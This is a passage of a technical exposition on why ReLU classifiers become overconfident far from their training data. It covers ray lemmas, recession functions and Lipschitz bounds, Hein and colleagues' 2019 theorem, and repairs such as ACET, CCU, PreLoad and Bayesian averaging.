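No single α₀ works for all rays. On the ray through (1, −0.999), x₁ + x₂ equals 0.001α, so h₁ switches on only at α = 1,000, and on the ray through (1, −0.999999) it switches on only at α = 1,000,000.

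The late switch barely changes the slopes. On the first of these rays, the slope of z₁ goes from 1.999 to 2, and the slope of z₂ goes from −1.999 to −1.997.

Continuity explains why the changes are so small. Suppose an output follows the formula sα + a before the switch at α₀ and s′α + a′ after it. The two formulas must agree at α₀, so

s′ − s = (a − a′)/α₀.

If no constant term exceeds B in absolute value, the slope changes by at most 2B/α₀. For z₂, the constant terms are 1 and −1, which gives the change of 2/1,000 found above.

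A discontinuous function has no such limit. Consider a router that selects the linear expert x₁ when x₂ ≥ 1 and an expert that always returns 0 otherwise:

f(x) = x₁ if x₂ ≥ 1, and f(x) = 0 if x₂ < 1.

Both regions are convex and both constant terms are zero. Along the ray α(1, δ), with δ small and positive, the output is 0 for α < 1/δ and equals α for α ≥ 1/δ. The slope changes from 0 to 1 no matter how late the switch occurs.

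### The Lipschitz bound

The same reasoning shows that every CPWA function has a Lipschitz constant. Take two inputs x and y. The regions cut the segment between them into finitely many stretches, and on a stretch from p to q the output changes by V(q − p). The length of this change is at most ‖V‖·‖q − p‖, where the norm ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which V lengthens any vector. Each stretch starts with the output at which the previous one ended, so we can add up the changes:

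‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ M‖y − x‖,

where M is the largest ‖V‖ over all full-dimensional regions. No smaller constant works, because an input that moves in the steepest direction inside the steepest region changes the output by exactly M per unit of distance. If f could jump between stretches, we would have to add the jumps, and a jump can be large even when x and y are almost equal.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) recall in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the constant of a composition is at most the product of its layers' constants. The ReLU has constant 1, so the product of the weight matrices' norms can be used in place of M. For the gap between the logits in the two-unit network, this product is √2·√5, which equals the gap's steepest slope. But for the network max(0, t) − max(0, −t), which returns t, the product is 2 while the true constant is 1.

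### The recession function

The recession function of f is the limit

f∞(x) = lim f(αx)/α as α grows.

By the ray lemma, f(αx) = αVx + a for all large enough α, where V and a belong to the outer region that the ray enters. The limit therefore exists for every x and equals Vx, which is the slope of f along the ray. Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies f∞(x) by the same number, so the recession function is determined by its values on the unit sphere.

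For a CPWA function, the recession function also approximates f at every input. To prove this for one output, we can use the max–min theorem, by which f is a maximum of minima of affine functions gᵢ(x) = vᵢ·x + aᵢ. In the version of Ovchinnikov (2018), in *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, these are exactly the affine functions that f equals on its regions. Now delete every constant term aᵢ. This changes each gᵢ by at most B, the largest |aᵢ|. If every number in a list changes by at most B, then so do the maximum and the minimum of the list. The new function

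f₀(x) = maxⱼ min_{i ∈ sⱼ} vᵢ·x

is therefore within B of f everywhere. Since f₀(αx) = αf₀(x), dividing by α gives

|f(αx)/α − f₀(x)| ≤ B/α.

The right-hand side goes to zero, so f₀ is the recession function. It is continuous, because it is a maximum of minima of linear functions. In short,

|f(x) − f∞(x)| ≤ B for every input x.

The routed experts show that this bound can fail when a function is discontinuous. For comparison, the continuous function max(0, x₂ − 1) has the same boundary and differs from its recession function, max(0, x₂), by at most 1 at every input. The routed function f equals x₁ for x₂ ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise, so its recession function f∞ is x₁ for x₂ > 0 and 0 for x₂ ≤ 0. At the input (t, ½), with t positive, f returns 0 while f∞ returns t. The difference grows without limit as t increases, even though B is zero and f is eventually affine along every ray. The recession function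 also jumps at x₂ = 0, which cannot happen if f is CPWA.

Continuity also makes the limiting slope along a ray independent of where the ray starts. Training data rarely surround the origin, so we might prefer to follow the ray z₀ + αu, where z₀ is a typical training input. By the Lipschitz bound, f(z₀ + αu) and f(αu) differ by at most M‖z₀‖ for all α, so both have the same slope in the limit. The starting point can matter when the function is discontinuous. For the routed experts, moving in the direction (1, 0) gives slope 0 from the origin but slope 1 from (0, 1).

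### Removing the biases

We don't need the max–min formula to compute the recession function of a ReLU network. Setting all biases to zero is enough, as Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, prove by following the difference between the two networks through the layers. They measure it by its largest entry:

1. Dropping the bias vector b of a layer adds at most the largest absolute entry of b.
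2. Multiplying by a weight matrix W enlarges the difference by a factor of at most ‖W‖∞, the largest sum of absolute values in any row.
3. ReLUs and max pooling never enlarge it.

The total is the sum of the layers' largest biases, each multiplied by the ‖W‖∞ of every later layer. This total is finite, and the network without biases doubles its output when the input doubles, so that network must be the recession function. The third step fails for step activations, which can turn an arbitrarily small difference into a difference of 1.

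For the two-unit network, the recession functions of the logits are

z₁∞ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

z₂∞ = 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The layer-by-layer bound on the distance is 1·3 + 1 = 4. The constant terms in the table of regions are all −1, 0 or 1, so the max–min bound is B = 1, which is the exact maximum for both logits. In larger networks, listing the regions is usually impractical, but we can still compute the looser layer-by-layer bound.

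Near the data, the biases are still essential. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) shows that ReLU networks without biases can approximate only functions that scale with their input, however many units the networks have. For any other continuous function, the error never falls below some fixed positive amount.

Ebrahim and colleagues need the recession function for DeepGOF-1, a statistical test of whether a logistic regression (a standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome) fits its data. The test arranges the differences between outcomes and predictions in a 6 × 6 grid, which a small convolutional network turns into a score. The test then compares this score with scores from data simulated under the fitted model.

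If the model is wrong in a particular way, the grid grows like √n times a fixed pattern, where n is the number of observations. The input to the network therefore moves outward in a fixed direction, apart from random noise, while the simulated scores stay bounded. If the recession function is positive in that direction, the probability of detecting the error tends to 1. Running the network once with its biases removed is enough to check this condition before collecting data.

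For five common patterns and their mirror images, the slopes ranged from 1.08 to 2.20. None of 250,000 random directions had a slope of zero or below. However, a deliberate search found a direction with slope −0.28, a checkerboard in which neighbouring cells have opposite signs, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors of that kind. Ebrahim and colleagues also measured the slopes directly for the five patterns, between 10⁶ and 2·10⁶ times the original pattern. These slopes matched those of the network without biases to about 15 decimal places.

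### One confidence threshold for many directions

The distance bound turns statements about slopes into statements about confidence. Take a classifier with K classes, and let B be the largest absolute constant term in any of its logits. Suppose that in direction x, the recession function of one logit exceeds all the others by at least γ > 0. At αx, that logit then leads every other logit by at least αγ − 2B, because each of the two logits can differ from its recession function by B. Putting this lead into the softmax gives a confidence of at least

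1/(1 + (K − 1) exp(2B − αγ)) ≥ 1 − (K − 1) exp(2B − αγ).

The confidence is therefore at least 1 − ε as soon as

α ≥ (log((K − 1)/ε) + 2B)/γ.

If x has length 1, α is the distance from the origin, and the threshold depends on the direction only through γ. Since the recession functions are continuous, γ is too, so it has a positive minimum on any closed set of directions where it is positive. Using that minimum in the formula gives a single distance beyond which the classifier is confident in all of those directions.

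We can check this in the two-unit network. In the direction (1, 0), the recession functions of the logits are 2 and 1, so γ = 1. For 99% confidence, the formula gives α ≥ log 100 + 2, about 6.6. The actual gap at (α, 0) is α once α ≥ 1, so the true threshold is log 99, about 4.6.

The same distance is enough for every direction in the quarter of the plane where x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, because the smallest γ over these directions is 1. The network therefore assigns every input in that quarter that lies at least 6.6 from the origin to the first class with at least 99% confidence.

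As γ approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, so no single threshold works for a set of directions in which γ gets arbitrarily close to zero. In the direction (3, 1), the two logits are equal at every α ≥ ¼, so the confidence stays at 50%. One degree clockwise, γ is about 0.055, and the formula gives a distance of about 120, while the true threshold is about 83. Throughout the wedge of directions where neither unit switches on, γ is zero and the confidence stays at about 73%.

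Without continuity, a common threshold can fail to exist even when no direction is close to a tie. Suppose that a router with three linear experts determines the gap between two logits:

| Region | Gap between the logits |
|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ |
| 0 < x₂ < 1 | 0 |
| x₂ ≤ 0 | −x₁ |

Across the directions from (1, 0) up to the diagonal (1, 1), no single distance guarantees 99% confidence, although confidence approaches 100% along each ray. The second class leads in the direction (1, 0) with γ = 1, and the first class leads in all the others with γ of at least 0.707. The gap has no constant terms, so the formula, if it applied, would give 99% confidence from a distance of about 6.5. But at (1000, ½) the gap is zero and the confidence is 50%, and the same is true if we replace 1,000 with any larger number.

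### GELU and SiLU networks

The layer-by-layer argument also works for networks that are not piecewise affine, as long as each activation stays within a fixed distance of the ReLU. GELU lies below the ReLU by |t|(1 − Φ(|t|)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This difference peaks at about 0.17, near t = ±0.75. SiLU lies below the ReLU by |t|/(1 + exp(|t|)), which peaks at about 0.28, near t = ±1.28.

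Now compare a GELU network without normalisation to the ReLU network with the same weights and biases. If the outputs of one hidden layer differ by at most c, the pre-activations of the next layer differ by at most ‖W‖∞c. Applying the ReLU to both sets of pre-activations would not enlarge this, and using GELU in one of the networks adds at most 0.17. The outputs of the next hidden layer therefore differ by at most

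‖W‖∞c + 0.17.

Repeating this through the network gives a constant that does not depend on the input. Both networks then have the same recession function, and the formula for the confidence threshold still holds if we add this constant to B. Ziomek and colleagues similarly note that the activations GELU and SiLU approach positive homogeneity for large inputs.

Replacing the ReLUs in the two-unit network with GELUs changes each logit by at most 3 × 0.17 = 0.51. The threshold for 99% confidence in the quarter-plane rises from 6.6 to about 7.6, or to about 8.3 with SiLU.

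For deep networks, the constant can be too large for the bound to be informative. With ten hidden layers and ‖W‖∞ = 3 in every layer after the first, the constant is about 15,000 for GELU. The limiting slopes are still correct, but the bound is informative only when the logits are far larger than 15,000.

The argument fails for gated units. SwiGLU multiplies SiLU(W₁x) by W₂x, so its output generally grows like α² along a ray, and dividing by α gives no finite limit. The same is true of the squared ReLU, which has two pieces, 0 and t². Ovchinnikov gives it as an example of a continuous function that is not a maximum of minima of its pieces.

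### Attention along rays

Dot-product attention is continuous but behaves differently. Take an attention layer with no normalisation before it and no biases, and multiply every token vector in the sequence X by α. The queries, keys and values all grow by the factor α, so the scores grow by α². The output for token i becomes

α Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(α) vⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ(α) is the softmax of the original scores multiplied by α². As α grows, all the weight moves to the token with the highest score, and the output divided by α approaches that token's value vector. The layer therefore has a recession function, which is the zero-temperature attention from the tropical models, with 1/α² as the temperature.

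This recession function can jump when another token becomes the most attended. In the two-token example with all matrices equal to 1, the scores for the first token are x₁² and x₁x₂. If x₂ is positive and x₁ is slightly above zero, the second token has the higher score. If x₁ is slightly below zero, the first token does. With x₂ = 100, this gives:

| x₁ | Attention output for token 1 | Recession function |
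|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 26.9 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 73.1 | 100 |

At x₁ = 0.01 the two differ by 26.9. At (1/t, t) the difference is about 0.27t for large t, so no constant B bounds it. On a large scale, attention therefore resembles the routed experts more than a ReLU network, even though its output never jumps. The distance bound for CPWA functions relied on both continuity and finitely many affine pieces, and attention has no affine pieces.

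The table also shows how steep attention can be, which is why it has no Lipschitz constant. A change of 0.02 in x₁ moves the output by 46.2. Kim and colleagues trace this steepness to tokens equal to the zero vector, which attend equally to every token. When each token is a single number, the slope of a zero token's output with respect to its own value includes the variance of all the tokens, multiplied by a constant from the weights. In the two-token example, this variance is the term x₂²/4 in the slope at x₁ = 0. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not give attention a Lipschitz constant.

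On a bounded set of inputs, such as token vectors with entries between 0 and 1, dot-product attention has a Lipschitz constant that depends on the set. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

Kim and colleagues propose a different score, the negative squared distance between query and key, and use the same matrix to compute both. They prove that this version, L2 attention, is Lipschitz on the whole input space. For a fixed model, their bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only about logarithmically with the number of tokens if we measure changes by the largest entry.

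In the two-token example, L2 attention also has the distance bound that dot-product attention lacks. Each token now has the highest possible score, zero, with itself. If the tokens are a distance r apart, the first token's output differs from x₁ by

r/(1 + exp(r²)),

which is never more than about 0.28. When the tokens are far apart, the exponential in the denominator outweighs r. The recession function is therefore x₁, with no jump, and at (0.01, 100) the output is almost exactly 0.01 instead of 73.1.

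## The 2019 proof that ReLU classifiers become certain far from their data

Confidence grows along a ray whenever one logit has a larger limiting slope than all the others. In a 2019 paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, Hein and colleagues proved that this happens along almost every ray if the network meets a condition that looks mild. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number would then make the classifier nearly certain of some class, even if the input resembles nothing in the training data.

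### The theorem and its proof

On each linear region the logits are Vx + a, where V and a depend on the region. By the theorem, if no V has two identical rows, then for every input x outside a set of zero volume, the confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

The proof has four steps:

1. By the ray lemma, αx stays in one outer region from some α₀ on. There the logit of class k is α vₖ·x + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V.
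2. Let c be the class with the largest slope vₖ·x. If no other class has the same slope, then c leads each other class s by α(v_c − v_s)·x + a_c − a_s, which grows without limit.
3. The confidence in class c is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead over s)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every exponential tends to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.
4. Classes c and s have the same slope only if (v_c − v_s)·x = 0. Since the two rows differ, this equation describes a hyperplane. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so all the ties lie on finitely many hyperplanes, which have no volume.

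These steps don't use continuity, so the theorem also covers hard routing between linear experts with fixed gate weights. The theorem does not apply to a network with step activations, because every V is zero and so all its rows are identical.

The theorem assumes more than its proof needs. The proof doesn't use the bounded regions, and it still holds if two rows are identical in an outer region, provided some third class always has the steepest slope there.

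### Two rays in the two-unit network

In the two-unit network from the first worked example, the ray α(2, 1) gives h₁ = max(0, 3α − 1) and h₂ = α. Once α ≥ 1/3, both units are active and the logits are

z₁ = 4α − 1 and z₂ = 5α − 1.

The second class leads by exactly α. The confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5, and 99.9% at α = log 999 ≈ 6.9. Closer to the origin, the confidence falls from 73% at α = 0 to 58% at α = 1/3, so the theorem describes only the far end of the ray.

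Along (−1, 0) both units are off at every α, so the logits stay at 0 and 1 and the confidence stays at 73%. V is the zero matrix here, as it is for a quarter of all directions. Its two rows are identical, so the theorem doesn't apply to this network. But the proof works one region at a time, so in the other three quarters the confidence still tends to 1 along every ray except the tie in the direction (3, 1).

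### How plausible is the condition?

Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak. They find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate it unless its output were constant. They add that a violation affects only inputs in that region.

As written, however, the condition fails for a common kind of network, in which the first hidden layer is fully connected, has no more units than there are inputs, and has linearly independent weight vectors. An example is a layer of 100 units on the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. In these networks every pattern of active and inactive units occurs somewhere, including the one with all units off. The network is constant in that region, so V is zero. If the weight vectors are at right angles, all 100 units are off in a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all directions, or about 8 in 10³¹. For such networks the result therefore holds for nearly every ray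 instead of "almost every ray", which makes no practical difference.

A ReLU network would violate the condition in every direction at once if its logits were constant outside some bounded set. Whether this is possible depends on the network's depth.

With one hidden layer and at least two inputs, a ReLU network's logits can't be constant everywhere far from the data unless they are constant everywhere. Each kink of such a network runs along a complete line or hyperplane, a fact that *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) also relies on. A function that is constant far away has no kinks there, so it has no kinks anywhere. It is then affine, and an affine function that is constant far away is constant everywhere. *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (2018) draws a similar conclusion for the small local bumps used in finite element methods. *Approximation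 capabilities of neural networks on unbounded domains* (Wang and Qu, 2019) proves a stronger version, that the absolute value of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on the plane has no finite integral unless the network is zero everywhere.

With two hidden layers it is easy. The function

max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)

is a pyramid over a diamond and zero everywhere else. Its first layer has four units, two for each absolute value, and its second layer has one. Wang and Qu show that networks of this depth can approximate any integrable function on the whole space, so the pyramid is not an isolated curiosity.

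The pyramid also remains zero far from the origin after small changes to its weights. Its second-layer unit has a negative weight on every first-layer unit, and far from the origin at least one of those first-layer units is large, so the second-layer unit outputs zero. A classifier whose last hidden layer consists of such units has constant logits far from the origin, and so does every classifier with nearly the same weights.

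If a network has two hidden layers and a first layer wider than its input, the exceptions to the theorem fill a set of weights with positive volume. Yet Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can solve the problem, and Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, write that the result holds for almost all ReLU networks.

We can even give any trained ReLU classifier constant logits far away without changing it near the data. Let

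P(x) = max(0, C − |x₁| − … − |x_d|)

and replace each logit z by max(−P, min(P, z)). The result is still CPWA, so a somewhat deeper ReLU network computes it exactly. Where P exceeds the absolute value of every logit, nothing changes. Where P is zero, all logits are zero and the classes are equally likely. In the two-unit network with C = 20, the logits along α(2, 1) are unchanged up to α ≈ 2.6, and from α = 3 on the confidence is exactly 50%.

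The obstacle is that ordinary training does nothing to favour such weights, and Hein and colleagues left open how to enforce identical rows in the outer regions.

Smooth activations rule out an exact solution of this type. Kratsios and Zamanlooy (2022) point out in *Do ReLU Networks Have An Edge When Approximating Compactly-Supported Functions?* that networks built from GELU, Swish or tanh are analytic, meaning that they equal a power series near every point. An analytic function that is zero outside a bounded set is zero everywhere.

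### Why a fixed temperature cannot help

A common way to make classifiers less confident is to divide all logits by a constant T > 1, the temperature, before applying softmax. This divides every lead by T, but a lead that grows without limit still does. In the two-unit network with T = 1,000, the confidence along α(2, 1) passes 99.9% at α ≈ 6,907 instead of 6.9.

With two classes, changing the temperature T does not change how inputs rank by confidence, because confidence increases with the size of the logit gap at every T. A distant input with a gap of 1,000 therefore gets higher confidence than any training image with a gap of 10, and a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs will accept the distant input if it accepts the training image. *Know Your Limits* (2020) extends this criticism to the most widely used uncertainty measures for ReLU classifiers and proves that their level of confidence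 carries over into regions without data.

Dividing the logits by a number that grows with the input, such as 1 + ‖x‖, would keep the confidence from approaching 100%. By the Lipschitz bound, the logits grow at most in proportion to ‖x‖, so the divided logits stay bounded. Along α(2, 1), the confidence would approach 61% as α grows. However, the classifier would no longer be piecewise affine, and its confidence near the data would change too.

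### Radial basis functions behave the other way

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are weighted sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training points x₁, …, x_N:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value of Σₗ |wₖₗ − wₛₗ| over all pairs of classes k and s. Every bump is at most exp(−γr²), so two logits differ by at most A exp(−γr²). With K classes, it follows that every class has a probability within ε of 1/K as soon as

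r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

For ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this happens at r ≈ 2.6. The distance is the same in every direction, and we measure it from the training data instead of the origin. Hein and colleagues say this behaviour was already known qualitatively, but they could find no reference for it. They call a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

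*The Compact Support Neural Network* (2021) combines the ordinary weighted sum and the RBF in one neuron, with a shape parameter that moves it from the first to the second. Except at the weighted-sum end, applying a ReLU makes the neuron's output zero outside a bounded set. Training starts from an ordinary network and gradually increases the parameter. The classifier detected out-of-distribution inputs better than competing methods on two of three datasets.

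### Training for low confidence on noise

Since they saw no way to prevent the effect, Hein and colleagues tried to weaken it during training. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of every training batch with noise images and adds a penalty:

average cross-entropy on real images + λ · average log confidence on noise images.

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The penalty is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. They set λ = 1 in their experiments. To make a noise image, they either shuffled the pixels of a training image or drew every pixel at random, then blurred the result and rescaled it to the full brightness range.

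Their second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), applies the penalty to the image near each noise image on which it finds the network most confident. Before every update, it takes 40 gradient steps to search for this image among those that differ from the noise image by at most 0.3 in any pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

The table gives the average confidence on fresh noise images and on adversarial noise, for which Hein and colleagues ran the same search with 200 steps. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Complete uncertainty corresponds to a confidence of 0.10 for the first three datasets and 0.01 for CIFAR-100.

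| Trained on | Noise: normal / CEDA / ACET | Adversarial noise: normal / CEDA / ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.10 / 0.16 |
| SVHN | 0.72 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.01 |

CEDA removes the confidence on ordinary noise, but removes it on the images that the search finds only for MNIST. ACET removes it on both kinds of image. Neither method reduces accuracy much. The largest increase in test error is from 31.97% to 32.74%, for CEDA on CIFAR-100.

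The noise in this test is generated the same way as the noise in training, so real images from other datasets are a harder test. On these, the benefit of ACET depends on how much the images differ from the training data. ACET lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but on CIFAR-100 images, which look much like its training data, the average stayed at 0.76.

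### How far is far away?

To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues took a random noise image, multiplied every pixel by α, and searched for the smallest α ≥ 1 at which the classifier was 99.9% confident. They repeated this 10,000 times for each network.

| Median α for 99.9% confidence | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| ACET | 3.0·10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |

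For normally trained networks the distances are modest. On MNIST the typical noise image needs only 50% more brightness.

ACET greatly changes the MNIST result, but the theorem still holds. With ten classes, 99.9% confidence requires the top logit to exceed the others by about 9.1 if the other nine are equal. With ACET, the network reaches this lead at α = 3·10¹⁵, so the lead grows by only about 3·10⁻¹⁵ per unit of α. The logits therefore have almost identical slopes in these directions, which is close to the case that the theorem's condition excludes. Real images will never be brightened by a factor of 3·10¹⁵, so the effect disappears in practice.

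This is not true of the other datasets. The median less than doubled on SVHN and did not change on CIFAR-100, even though ACET had removed nearly all confidence on adversarial noise there. The training penalty covers only images near the normal brightness range, and low confidence in that range evidently does not have to extend beyond it.

The scaled images also cover few directions. Random noise with pixels between 0 and 1 makes an angle of about 30 degrees with the all-white image, while a typical random direction is almost at right angles to it. To test more directions, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, also moved noise images a distance of 10,000 in random directions. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images. For normally trained networks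 on five datasets, it also accepted between 99.7% and 100% of the distant inputs.

### The objection that images live in a box

Real images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so every ray eventually leaves the range of valid images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded domain. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes the same point.

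They reply that scaling can still lead to confident mistakes inside the box. In a further test, they scaled up noise images, brought them back into the box by setting every pixel above 1 to 1, and counted how many were classified with more than 95% confidence.

| Share above 95% confidence | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
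| ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Normally trained networks are confident about nearly all of these images. But projection changes the images substantially and moves them off the original ray, so the results are only loosely related to the theorem. If the scale is the same as in the first test, projection at α = 28.1 turns about 96% of the pixel values completely white. At α = 3·10¹⁵ every pixel is white, so most of the ACET trials on MNIST would test the same white image.

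The results on adversarial noise are better evidence. Those images differ from ordinary noise by at most 0.3 per pixel, and normally trained networks gave them an average confidence that rounds to 1.00. So high confidence on meaningless images is a real problem in and around the box, but the theorem does not explain it.

Restricting the inputs to a bounded domain, such as the box, guarantees that the confidence stays below some number less than 1, but this number may be too close to 1 to be useful. In the two-unit network, the confidence on the unit square is at most 88%, reached at the corner (1, 1). Multiplying the output weights and biases by 10 changes no predicted class but raises the maximum to 99.9999998%.

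Conversely, a network can behave correctly far outside the box and still fail inside it. To avoid affecting results on real images, the clamp P from above must be large on the whole box. It then makes the network uncertain about every distant input but doesn't change its confidence on any noise image inside the box.

The objection is weaker for measurements without a fixed upper limit, such as sensor readings or laboratory values, because a faulty sensor or a wrong unit can multiply an input by 1,000. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of the theorem, which is about ReLU networks. The conclusion carries over to GELU and SiLU networks without normalisation or gating, which have the same recession function as the corresponding ReLU network, but not to transformers in general.

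### Repairs with guarantees

Meinke and Hein gave the first proof of low confidence far from the data for a modified ReLU classifier. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), keeps the network and adds two density models, one for the training images and one for a large collection of unrelated images. Let ρ(x) be the first density divided by the second, and let pₖ(x) be the softmax probability from the ReLU network. With K classes, CCU reports

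(ρ(x) pₖ(x) + λ/K) / (ρ(x) + λ),

where λ is the assumed ratio of unrelated to ordinary inputs, which they set to 1. Where the training density dominates, this is close to pₖ(x). Where the other density dominates, it is close to 1/K. All classes receive the same extra term, so the predicted class never changes.

Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and the guarantee depends on their widths. Every Gaussian for the unrelated images must be wider than every Gaussian for the training images. Far from the data, the narrower ones then fall off faster and ρ(x) goes to zero. Since pₖ(x) is at most 1, the reported confidence is at most

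(1/K)(1 + (K − 1) ρ(x)/λ),

however certain the ReLU network is. Take two classes, one input, and two Gaussians centred at zero with widths 1 and 2. Then ρ(x) = 2 exp(−3x²/8), and even if the network is completely certain everywhere, CCU's confidence is 83% at x = 0 and 50.2% at x = 4.

The theorem uses only the two density models to give an explicit distance from the training set beyond which the confidence is at most (1 + ε)/K. Meinke and Hein measure this distance with a metric that accounts for how pixels vary together, because plain distance compares images poorly.

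CCU also overcomes the objection about the box, since the same densities give guarantees for whole neighbourhoods of a noise image. Moving by at most R from x₀ changes the distance to any Gaussian's centre by at most R. This bounds the training density from above and the other density from below, which gives an upper bound on ρ throughout the ball of radius R around x₀.

Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images and found, around each, the largest ball on which CCU's confidence is guaranteed to stay below 1.1/K. They searched those balls for points where other classifiers were more confident than on a typical test image. For normally trained networks, they found such a point for every noise image on all five datasets. The same was true of networks trained with outlier exposure, which trains for low confidence on real unrelated images but does not search around them for high-confidence points.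 For ACET, they found such a point for at most 3.5% of the images. The comparison favours CCU because its own guarantee determined the size of the balls, but the other classifiers were still overconfident at the points the search found.

Meinke and Hein say that CCU does not reduce accuracy. On four of the datasets, the test error was within 0.2 percentage points of the normal network's, but on CIFAR-100 it rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

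Later work aimed at stronger guarantees near the data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) certifies low confidence around unrelated images with almost no loss of accuracy, even on CIFAR-10. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) measures confidence along straight lines that start at CIFAR-100 images instead of the origin, and searches for directions in which confidence does not fall.

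Rashid and colleagues avoid density models altogether. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar inputs and trains it on unrelated images. If G(x) is the list of values in the last hidden layer, the logit of the new class is

w₁G₁(x)² + … + wₙGₙ(x)² + b, with every weight wᵢ positive.

The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to G, so the squares eventually overtake them if G grows. If G stays bounded, so do the ordinary logits. Either way, the confidence in an ordinary class cannot tend to 1. An extra class with a linear logit doesn't guarantee this, because it only adds one more row to V, and another class can have a steeper slope.

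We can add such a class to the two-unit network, with w₁ = w₂ = 0.01 and b = 0. Along α(2, 1), its logit is 0.01((3α − 1)² + α²), which overtakes the second class only at α ≈ 50. From α = 7 to α = 48, the network assigns the second class more than 99.9% confidence. Along (−1, 0), both hidden units are zero, so the new logit stays at 0 and the second class remains the top class at every distance, with 58% confidence. PreLoad's guarantee thus rules out certainty in the limit, but not high confidence at finite distances. Rashid and colleagues also prove that the new class wins along almost every ray, under a row condition on the last hidden layer that this direction violates.

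In the test at distance 10,000, PreLoad accepted none of the distant inputs, while outlier exposure accepted between 57% and 100%. PreLoad's squares made little difference on real images from other datasets. When the training set was CIFAR-100, PreLoad accepted 25.9% of the unrelated images, an extra class with a linear logit accepted 27.5%, and a normally trained network accepted 77.2%. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the last hidden layer also rejected every distant input, but it accepted 66.0% of the unrelated real images.

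The ray lemma can also help guarantee low confidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) predicts how single cells respond to interventions. It uses a ReLU network to turn each input into a list of features, and estimates the amount of evidence from the density of those features. It relies on a theorem from earlier work that if the rows of V are linearly independent in every region, then Vx is nonzero for almost every x. The features therefore go to infinity along the ray, and their density tends to zero. Requiring linear independence is stricter than requiring that no rows be identical. A single feature that is constant in an outer region violates it, because its row of V is zero.

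## Bayesian ReLU networks far from their data

The 2019 theorem concerns a network with one fixed set of weights. Training picks that set, but many others fit the training data almost as well, and their predictions differ far from the data. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the networks' predictions over that distribution. Each network may give one class a probability near 1 at a distant input, but the average does so only if nearly all of them favour the same class.

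With two classes, the output probabilities depend only on f(x), the first logit minus the second. The first class has probability σ(f(x)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). In the simplest case, there is one input and one weight, so f(x) = wx. If training gives w = 1, the ordinary classifier's confidence at x = α is σ(α), which tends to 1 as α grows.

Now let w be Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, so that w is positive with probability about 84%. For large α, networks with positive w give the first class a probability near 1 and the others give it a probability near 0, so the average probability tends to about 84%. The logit at α has mean α and variance α². Its standard deviation therefore grows as fast as its mean, and the share of networks with a negative logit stays at about 16% however large α becomes.

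### The probit formula

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove a result of this kind for ReLU networks in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They need the average of σ over a Gaussian logit, which has no closed form, so they replace σ(t) with Φ(√(π/8) t), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The two curves have the same slope at zero and differ by at most about two percentage points.

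The replacement has an exact average. Φ(√(π/8) t) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z lies below √(π/8) t. If t is itself Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the average is the probability that Z − √(π/8) t is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean −√(π/8) m and variance 1 + πv/8. Converting from Φ back to σ gives a confidence of σ(|z|), where

z = m/√(1 + (π/8)v).

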